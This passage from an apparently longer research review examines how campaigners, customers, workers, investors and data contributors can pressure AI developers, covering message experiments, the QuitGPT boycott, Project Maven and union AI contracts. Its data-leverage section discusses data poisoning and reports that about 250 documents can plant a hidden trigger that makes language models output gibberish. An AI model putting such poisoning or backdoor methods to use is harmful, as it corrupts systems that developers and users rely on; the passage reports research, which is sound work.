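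Focus groups offer a possible reason why jobs did worse in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Harm to other people may be easier to see as a political problem. *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study of 16 worries, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. The top worries were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. This ranking differs from the earlier ones, which is another sign that the harms people worry about most aren't always the ones they will act on.

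### Do warnings of extinction do any harm?

The extinction message came last in both experiments. Some critics think it is also harmful, because talk of a future catastrophe distracts people from discrimination, misinformation and other problems that AI is causing now.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They showed different stories to different groups among about 10,800 people in the US and UK, including some about catastrophe and some about present harms. The catastrophe stories made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that present harms remained the greater worry.

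This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of concern to divide among AI issues. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which do have limited space and time. A minister who spends a year negotiating over extinction risk might have less time for a bill on automated hiring, even if voters care about both.

It is also unclear why extinction messaging does so badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with anything so far from their own experience. These explanations are plausible and come from other areas of psychology, but the message test didn't check any of them, and people might instead not believe the claim.

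Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample, since it also threatens everyone, and the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion about it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, the prospect of catastrophe can move people, but warnings about AI are less effective because no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has happened.

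A more vivid story might help with that. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* compared several accounts of AI risk, most of them from real news reports, and found that the most compelling was an invented story about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by an AI. The experiment was about how people perceive risk, so it doesn't show that the story would make them act. But campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe may do better by describing a single victim than human extinction.

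### Changing minds and getting signatures

A message can change people's minds without moving them to act. The best evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the control groups, the conversation was not political. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

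The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the conversation that most changed people's opinion of a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

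With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But a more direct comparison in the second experiment fits the same pattern. Telling the model to give people facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

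This may be because the two effects happened to different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already supported it. Information can persuade a sceptic, but a supporter who hasn't acted may need a nudge instead. Majorities already favour AI regulation, so many campaigners need to get supporters to act and would gain little from a message that mainly wins agreement.

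Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and think it might be difficult to get as much attention from people who aren't paid. Signing a petition is also easy, and someone who signs after a seven-minute chat may not intend to attend a planning meeting or change their vote. None of the petitions they give as examples concerned AI, so campaigners can learn more from the study about how to ask for action than about which AI harm to mention.

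### What a Harvard audience can show

The strongest recent evidence that warnings of extinction can persuade people comes from a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI. He talked for 13 minutes, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes, and took questions from the audience.

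Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event how likely they thought it was that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that developers proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority, already at 93%, rose to 96%. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
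|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing that AI might kill everyone, and before the talk they put the chance at about 50% on average. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the median answer was 5%. A talk that persuades people curious enough to attend might bore or annoy those who would never have come. Only 89 of about 180 attendees answered the survey both times, and some of them may have given the answer they thought was expected. No comparison group heard a different talk, and the two men who ran the event also analysed the results.

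The survey didn't measure whether anyone joined a group, gave money or wrote to a politician. Even if the talk changed minds, Hackenburg's experiments are a reason not to assume that people then acted.

The audience still matters when a campaign needs only a few committed volunteers. Its organisers are recruiting people who choose to turn up, and they lose little if everyone else stays at home. A message that comes last in a national sample could therefore be the best at recruiting the few hundred people who will give up their weekends.

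### The messages that legislators hear

Like campaigners, the technology industry tries to frame AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony, and Leach finds that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They told stories about what AI had done and would do, and used these stories to argue for some kinds of regulation and dismiss others as anything from unworkable to "anti-American".

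This is subtler than opposing regulation outright. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to create an agency that would license powerful models. A company can accept regulation and still strongly influence which rules seem reasonable. Leach gives the example of privacy. For years, technology executives told senators that privacy meant letting people choose what to disclose. Under that definition, a company has to ask for consent but doesn't have to collect less data.

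People who object to a technology can also be prejudged as a certain sort of person. Leach describes the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed in the 1950s and which eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When farm workers' representatives sued over the use of public money, many observers dismissed them as enemies of progress, and their complaint about who gained and who lost received little attention.

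Leach's study is a close reading of what people said, so it can't show that the testimony changed a senator's mind. Senators may also have invited industry witnesses because few others knew how the models worked. But the study does identify a disadvantage for the public, since a company can explain its view to a senator in person, while most voters' views are represented at the hearing only through poll results.

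The industry's advisers run message experiments too. *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026), by the corporate advisory firm Teneo, tested arguments on 2,004 British adults in a randomised experiment. Teneo also surveyed 102 members of parliament.

### Should campaigners lead with nearby harms or with catastrophe?

The main argument for leading with nearby harms is that more people respond to them. Hoes and Gilardi's results also suggest that concern about one kind of harm doesn't reduce concern about another. Trippenbach and colleagues, who worry about catastrophe, think that anger over jobs and children can make voters care enough about AI to demand broader laws. A rule that developers must test chatbots for danger to children needs testers with access to the models, a system for reporting incidents and a regulator who can impose penalties. A government could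 later use all three for more extreme risks. Britain's Online Safety Act is an encouraging precedent, because concern about children helped to produce it and the government later extended it to AI chatbots.

The main objection is that campaigners may win the wrong remedies, because a company can often fix a local harm without changing how it develops AI. Waging Nonviolence describes a Google data centre in Uruguay that would have used 2 million gallons of drinking water a day during a severe shortage. After a campaign, Google made the project smaller and agreed not to use water for cooling, and the data centre went ahead. This was a real victory for people worried about drinking water, but it did very little to slow the development of dangerous models.

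Public anger could also lead to rules that are too broad. Many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction like most uses of AI and want to stop only the few systems that might escape human control. They worry that politicians will hear that the public dislikes AI in general and restrict useful medical software while developers keep training larger models. They would prefer a smaller movement that points politicians to the scientists who can explain the danger.

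Whether a remedy is wrong depends on what the campaigner wanted, and for AI Now, lower electricity bills would be a success in themselves. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement divided between people who care most about immediate harms and people who care most about extinction. A message that attracts both groups won't settle what they should ask for once they have a politician's attention.

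A group that exists to prevent extinction also has an honesty problem if it recruits people by talking only about water. Those people may feel used when they learn the group's purpose, and opponents will be eager to tell them. The group can avoid this by saying openly that it cares about both issues, and the experiments give it little reason to fear doing so.

The FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories about inevitable harm and instead explain how people could design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. This could make people who think they can't avoid AI less fatalistic, but it might also reduce the anger that Social Change Lab associates with action.

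The best message probably depends on whom a campaign needs to persuade. To threaten a politician's seat, it needs many voters who care at least a little, which favours messages about the environment, jobs and children. To lobby a legislature or recruit volunteers for an organisation, it needs fewer people with more commitment. ControlAI, a British campaign group with three full-time staff, used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

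Warnings of catastrophe may not always be a weak public message either. Both message tests took place before September 2026, when, as Ortutay and Sanders note, even the leaders of some AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In that month's AP-NORC poll, about as many Americans cared about keeping AI under human control as about protecting workers. Messages about "human control" may succeed where messages about "extinction" fail, because they describe something people want to keep rather than a death they would prefer not to think about. Researchers could test this by showing people one of the two messages and asking them to sign a petition for a specific law, such as one requiring AI to be tested before release. This would show both whether people will act and what they will demand.

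## Can customers, workers and investors change a developer's incentives?

Customers, workers and investors can put pressure on a developer without waiting for a legislature to pass a law, because the developer needs their money or labour. Customers can cancel subscriptions, workers can threaten to resign, and investors who own shares can vote against the company's managers.

### What boycotts and protests cost companies

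For *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied boycotts of large listed companies that five American newspapers had reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no significant difference.

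The 37% figure is probably too high to expect for new campaigns, because the sample included only boycotts that newspapers covered. The study also used sales figures from before each boycott. It therefore shows that companies with weak sales were no easier to influence, but not that a company would ignore a boycott that sharply reduced its sales.

However, King says in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott barely affects revenue, because people keep buying out of habit and the boycotters may never have been customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably weren't eating there. Sales can also recover after a drop. Americans bought less French wine in 2003 to punish France for opposing the Iraq war, but sales were back to normal after about eight months.

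Share prices offer another way to measure the damage. King and the sociologist Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against listed companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. For each day around a protest, they compared the company's share return with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

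King and Soule estimated a and b from each share's behaviour over the previous 239 days. They then added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before the protest, in case news leaked early, to five days after it. On average, shares ended up about 1% below the expected level. When they left out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a merger or layoffs, the shortfall was 0.4%.

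The number of protesters made no significant difference, but the subject did. Returns were about 4 percentage points lower when protesters raised labour issues and 5.6 points lower when they raised consumer issues. Each extra paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points. Companies that had received a lot of news coverage over the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults. This is discouraging for AI campaigners, because newspapers write about the leading developers almost every day.

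King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found a similar effect for boycotts. Across 177 cases, the target's shares fell by an average of 0.46% when activists announced the boycott. Continued press coverage tended to push the price down further. Celebrity support nearly quadrupled later coverage but had no measurable effect on the share price at the announcement. Admired companies' shares held up better at first, but these companies received more than four times as many follow-up articles as companies outside *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking.

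Together, these studies suggest that boycotts work mainly by generating bad publicity, which a company can respond to without conceding anything. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies advertise their good deeds, which dilutes the activists' accusations without mentioning them. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". King has also suggested that companies might do better to wait for the public to move on to another controversy.

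### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI developer so far is QuitGPT, which began in early 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the tipping point for many organisers was the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money). Others joined because US immigration authorities were screening job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

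The campaign grew much faster after 27 February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2026), QuitGPT said the deal allowed "any lawful purpose", including surveillance and "killer robots". But according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. Both descriptions could be partly right if the contract listed limits but let the government decide what they meant.

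According to Futurism, QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions and spread the word. It was less clear about what OpenAI could do to end the boycott, whereas Greenpeace had told Coca-Cola exactly which gases to stop using. Common Dreams quotes QuitGPT's argument that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned, so that "we can push OpenAI over the edge." A company has little reason to make concessions to people who want it to fail.

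QuitGPT's claimed number of supporters rose quickly, but what it counted also changed. *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal* (Roya News, 2026) gives the March total, and *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Tom's Guide, 2026) gives the June total.

| Date in 2026 | Number claimed | What it counted |
|---|---:|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who signed a pledge saying they had cancelled or would cancel |
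| February | 700,000 | Supporters of the boycott |
| Early March | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared a message or registered on the website |
| June | 4 million | People who "took action", based on signatures, social media shares and app data |

Someone who signed up, posted about it and deleted the app might count three times in the June total. *Raving Against the Machine*, a sympathetic article, nevertheless says the campaign got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

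*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives independent estimates of app use from the company Sensor Tower. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous day's rate, and the number of one-star reviews rose by 775%. But the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and worldwide daily use was growing again by Monday. Uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription, so these figures can't show how much revenue OpenAI lost.

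### Leaving or switching?

Many of the people who left ChatGPT probably went to another chatbot. QuitGPT encouraged this by recommending Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and smaller services that it considered more private. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US at ChatGPT's expense.

The switch to Claude was small compared with ChatGPT's audience, according to Lee's figures. Claude's daily users in the US rose by 12% on the Friday, 5% on the Saturday and 8% on the Sunday, a combined rise of about 27%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the US and all of Claude's new users had left ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost about 0.45% of its users to Claude (27% ÷ 60). The rest of the 2% drop might include people who chose Gemini or gave up chatbots, as well as normal weekly variation.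 Nobody seems to have tracked individual users to find out.

Whether switching helps depends on the campaigner's goal. PauseAI wants all the leading developers to stop, and a new Claude subscription funds one of them. But someone who wants developers to refuse certain military work might prefer that customers switch rather than just leave, because switching rewards the company that refused. Claude's revenue from in-app purchases rose by 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday. The boycott may therefore have changed Anthropic's incentives more than OpenAI's, by showing that refusing a government contract can attract customers.

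OpenAI kept the contract but made one change. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that the company first defended the deal by pointing to "technical safeguards". On 2 March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would add wording to bar the intentional use of its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, and admitted it had rushed the announcement. Customers, employees and civil liberties groups had all been complaining, so we can't tell how much the boycott contributed.

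The boycott also did not resolve the organisers' original complaint about political donations. Boycotted American companies have tended to reduce their campaign contributions, but Brockman was donating his own money. The organisers have since started QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign by more than 50 groups asking politicians to refuse money from another super PAC that Brockman supports.

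Critics also accuse AI's opponents of hypocrisy. In TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026), the chief executive Cyrus Beschloss says that people who call themselves anti-AI still use it. Someone can use a product and still have good reasons to want the law to restrict it. But using AI makes a threat to stop using it less convincing, particularly when the person's employer or university expects them to use it.

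### Why researchers have more power than customers

Losing a leading researcher would affect a developer more than losing one of its millions of subscribers. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes an expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but the best researchers can still earn $5 million or more a year. Replacing them is slow because the work often requires doctorate-level knowledge and experience with enormous clusters of chips that few people have used.

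Employees used this power in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. This showed that staff could overturn a board decision, but they did it to restore the chief executive. Many were also about to sell shares at a high price, so they had a financial reason to want him back. A walkout over safety might cost them that money.

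Researchers' power has other limits. Executives control the money needed to train a model, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars or more. When people resign because they can't change the company's direction, others eventually take their place. Some departing staff start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI, which can create a more careful developer but also adds another competitor. If AI systems take over more of the research, developers will need fewer researchers, and threats to leave will have less effect.

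Employees who stay can raise concerns and still be overruled. OpenAI employees noticed a user's violent writings and wanted to alert the police, but managers decided against it, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026). The user later became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The public learned of the disagreement afterwards, and a lawsuit followed.

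### From Project Maven to the Pentagon dispute

The best-known employee revolt over AI concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave "the business of war", and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. That October, it cited those principles when it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract.

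Giving way on the Maven contract cost Google fairly little. Executives had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, although internal emails suggested the work could eventually bring in $250 million a year. Google had far larger sources of income. It was also competing for engineers who could easily find work elsewhere.

The victory didn't stop the programme, because the Pentagon used other contractors, including Palantir. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 workers after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025, it deleted its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. The promise had lasted more than six years, but employees had no way to enforce it.

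The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began differently, because Anthropic's own leaders were the ones refusing. Hundreds of people at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed an open letter asking their leaders to support Anthropic's limits. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. If all the developers refused together, none would lose the work to a rival.

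OpenAI announced its deal while people were still signing the letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the deal in March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the government.

The two disputes had different results partly because refusing was riskier in the second. In 2018, Google could decide not to renew a small contract without the government punishing it. In 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other companies that worked for the military. An executive at another developer could see the risk of refusing. The staff letter had a sensible answer to the problem of competition, but its signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything, and most of them kept working after OpenAI signed.

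Employees may still have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms. If its researchers had joined because of its stated values, accepting the terms could have driven some of them away. King points out in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that a public controversy can damage morale and recruitment. Few companies depend as much on recruitment as an AI developer does. But this is a guess about what Anthropic's leaders considered, since they also had their own reasons for refusing.

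### What workers can put in a contract

Workers who use AI, or might be replaced by it, have won terms that last longer than a company's promise. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118. Under the writers' new contract, a studio can't treat AI output as a writer's work or force a writer to use AI, and it has to tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. The actors' contract requires studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of them and to pay the actor when they use it.

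The contracts still let studios create wholly artificial performers, though studios must notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain. The writers' union didn't win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts and only kept the right to object. The contracts bind only the studios, so a developer such as OpenAI can keep training the same models.

Later contracts have filled some of these gaps. Video game performers began a strike in July 2024 and approved a new agreement a year later. It requires consent for digital copies and lets performers suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from using the copies to produce new material. In Britain, 99% of members of the actors' union Equity who voted said they would refuse digital scanning on set, but the union still had to reach an agreement.

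The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026, partly over AI, and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time.

A union can enforce a contract after the strike ends and the press loses interest, whereas Google's staff had no way to enforce the company's principles. But the 2023 Hollywood contracts lasted only three years, and by early 2026 people in the industry were already talking about another strike. Unions may have to defend the same protections every few years, against studios with better AI and perhaps less need for their members.

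### Votes that shareholders can lose by design

Shareholders can propose a resolution for a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2020, an investor must have held at least $25,000 of shares for one year, $15,000 for two or $2,000 for three. Most resolutions are only advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority vote. The vote still shows how many investors are unhappy, and directors who ignore it might face a challenge when they seek re-election.

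After the Hollywood strikes, the American union federation AFL-CIO filed shareholder proposals asking several technology and entertainment companies to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they followed. In 2024, the proposals won 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. Both failed, but those are high figures for resolutions that management opposed.

Investors are more willing to ask a company for information than to ask it to give up sales. In 2019, Amazon shareholders voted on two proposals about Rekognition, its facial recognition software. A proposal for an independent study of its effects on civil rights got 27.5% of the vote, while a proposal to stop selling it to governments unless the board found that it didn't violate those rights got 2.4%. Amazon suspended police use of the software the following year, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd,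 and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The shareholder votes may have contributed, but the protests and the national argument about policing seem much more likely to have caused the change.

At some companies, outside investors can't win even if they all agree. Alphabet, which owns Google, has a class of shares with ten votes each, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of the total vote. The result of a resolution they oppose is roughly:

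reported support = outsiders' share of the votes × proportion of outsiders in favour

Suppose a company's founders have 51% of the votes and outside shareholders have 49%. If the founders oppose a resolution, it would get about 29% of the total vote with the support of 60% of the outside votes (0.49 × 0.60), and 49% with the support of all of them. Campaigners can publicise how the outside shareholders voted, but the founders can still reject the demand. Mark Zuckerberg has similar voting control over Meta.

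In November 2025, the SEC's staff said that for the next season of annual meetings they would stop ruling on most companies' requests to leave a resolution off the ballot. This gave other companies more freedom to avoid a vote. An investor who thinks a company has wrongly excluded a proposal can go to court, but that is expensive for someone with $25,000 of shares.

Private ownership is an even stronger barrier, because a member of the public can't buy a few shares in a private developer and file a resolution. Campaigners can approach listed companies that have invested in these developers, such as Microsoft, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. But Microsoft's shareholders would have to persuade Microsoft's managers, who would then have to persuade OpenAI.

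A stock-market listing would give the public a more direct way to influence a developer. In June 2026, Tom's Guide noted reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a possible share sale, and QuitGPT issued a new statement against the company that week. The timing made sense because a company preparing to sell shares has a special reason to avoid bad publicity. Once listed, it must also tell investors about serious risks to its business. Campaigners could quote those disclosures, and investors could sue if they were misleading.

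Resolutions would take longer, because under the 2020 rules someone who first bought $25,000 of shares at a listing in late 2026 couldn't propose one until late 2027. The company could also issue shares with unequal votes. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's directors. Unless the companies changed those arrangements, the public could own most of either developer, even with equal votes, without being able to replace the people who run it.

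## Can people use the data they supply as leverage?

AI developers need data, and much of it comes from people who never agreed to supply it. Developers train models on web pages, forum posts and photographs, and many also learn from how customers use their products. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that this dependence gives the public power, because people can make a company's technology worse, or a competitor's better, by choosing what data they supply.

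### Withholding, degrading and redirecting data

In a data strike, people stop supplying data or delete what they have already supplied. They can sometimes keep using the service, for example by shopping on Amazon without writing reviews. In data poisoning, people supply misleading data to make the technology work less well. People can also give their data to a competitor they prefer, which Vincent and colleagues call conscious data contribution. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in 2026 did this if their settings let Anthropic train on their conversations.

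| Method | Main obstacles | What a small group can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Data strike | The service gets worse for the strikers, and deleting old data may require a privacy law | Very little |
| Data poisoning | It is deceptive, may be illegal and can harm other users | A lot, until the company notices |
| Giving data to a competitor | People need the legal right and the tools to move their data | A lot, if the competitor is small |

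The differences in the last column come from diminishing returns. A thousand film ratings can improve a new recommendation system a lot, but they add almost nothing to one that already has a billion. A thousand strikers would therefore barely affect a large company, but they could noticeably improve a start-up's product by giving it their data. The start-up would still need money and chips to compete.

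Deleting data may also come too late, because a company can keep a model that has already learned from it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them, which the customers couldn't have forced it to do by themselves.

### How large does the group have to be?

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how much of a company's training data a group must control to change what a model learns. In their main example, the group wants the model to connect a signal with a particular label. For instance, freelancers might want a job platform's software to label them as web developers whenever their résumés contain an inconspicuous mark. The group's success, S, is the probability that the model gives the chosen label to a random person's data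 after the signal is added to it.

If members can change both their data and the labels attached to it, their success has a guaranteed minimum. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it as:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] / (1 − 2ε)

- α is the group's share of the training data.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal.
- Δ is the most by which any other label beats the chosen one in ordinary data that contains the signal. It is at most 1.
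- ε is how far the company's model falls short of the best possible one. If the model is perfect, ε is 0 and the final fraction is just Δ.

Suppose the model is perfect, Δ is 1 (the worst case for the group) and one in 1,000 ordinary résumés already contains the signal. A group with 0.2% of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 1 − (0.998 / 0.002) × 0.001, or about 50%. A group with 1% is guaranteed at least 1 − (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.001, or about 90%. A rarer signal can make up for having fewer members. If only one in 10,000 ordinary résumés contained it, the smaller group's minimum would rise to about 95%.

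Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés, using a small language model that predicted people's skills. When the group could change both text and labels, it succeeded consistently with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 1% to 5% of the data, depending on the skill, and could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction. The text-only result is more relevant to most people because companies usually decide how to label their data.

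The experiment shows that a small group can influence a model's predictions, which is different from influencing a company's decisions. Freelancers benefit directly if the software recommends them. A group that wants a developer to delay its next model can't get the delay just by changing the model's predictions, so it would have to threaten to damage the model and offer to stop in exchange for the delay.

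Such a group would also struggle to recruit. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining costs each member c, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person joins only if:

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If the burden of joining equals 20% of the benefit a member gets from success, and outsiders get half that benefit, the group's success rate must exceed 40% before joining is worthwhile. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the rate would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible. Safer AI would benefit everyone whether or not they joined, so a campaign for it would need members willing to act for other reasons.

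### Mistakes, rivals and defences

The group in Hardt's study follows its instructions perfectly and has no opponents. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes, such as using the wrong symbol. In some cases, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one twice its size with a 40% error rate. An online campaign that attracts thousands of careless supporters could therefore achieve less than a small, disciplined one.

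A second group can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows that the guaranteed minimum falls when groups use overlapping signals for different goals. If the second group is twice as large as the first and 10% of its altered data contains the first group's signal, the first group's minimum falls by 20 percentage points, assuming a perfect model. This reduction doesn't apply to groups that share a goal.

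Small groups may be able to influence large models as well as small ones. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a hidden trigger. That was enough for models with 600 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and for models with 13 billion, although the larger ones had trained on over 20 times as much text. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes from a mathematical model that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to organised groups. But gibberish is easy to induce, and neither result shows that a few hundred documents could make a model more honest or cautious.

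Companies can also weaken this leverage by changing how they train models. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange et al., 2025) studies differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. The training method caps how much each example can change the model and then adds random noise. This also weakens the effect of a group that coordinates its data, so the group needs more members to get the same result. A company that adopts the method to protect privacy could reduce its users' influence without meaning to.

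### Does refusing AI crawlers lead to payment?

Website owners have a simpler way to withhold data. Developers collect web pages with programs called crawlers, and owners can request that particular crawlers skip their site by naming them in a file called robots.txt. By the end of 2023, 48% of the most popular news websites in ten countries were refusing OpenAI's crawler, according to the journalism researcher Richard Fletcher.

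Refusals of AI crawlers spread quickly at first. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a collection of web pages that developers often use for training, and found that within a year refusals had spread to at least 5% of its text and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Growth has since slowed, according to research reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), and a small but growing number of sites now explicitly invite AI crawlers, presumably so that chatbots will mention them.

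A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers often ignore it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) scores their compliance from 0 to 1. AI search crawlers, which fetch pages to help answer users' questions, scored 0.895 when a site asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages, 0.673 when it limited them to certain pages, and 0.348 when it told them to stay out almost entirely. The 0.895 may overstate compliance, since a crawler that rarely visits will leave long gaps anyway. Crawlers that collect training data may behave differently. Site owners can get more protection from a company such as Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and can block crawlers it recognises.

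Some publishers that control access to their work have sold licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. But it is hard to attribute such deals to publishers refusing AI companies' crawlers. The Associated Press made a deal with OpenAI in July 2023, a month before OpenAI explained how sites could refuse its crawler. Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google in early 2024, reportedly for $60 million a year, and tightened its restrictions on other crawlers afterwards. The *New York Times* did refuse crawlers before it licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025, but by then it had also sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Refusal probably helps a publisher to bargain if it also has a legal claim or a steady supply of new material.

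The people who wrote the material may have no say in these deals. When the programming forum Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, some users tried to delete or deface their own answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of those users.

### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

People who can't keep their words out of a model might still influence it through what they write. Developers train language models on news reports, novels and research papers about AI, and a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might be more likely to act treacherously. If so, campaigners' warnings about AI could make models slightly more dangerous.

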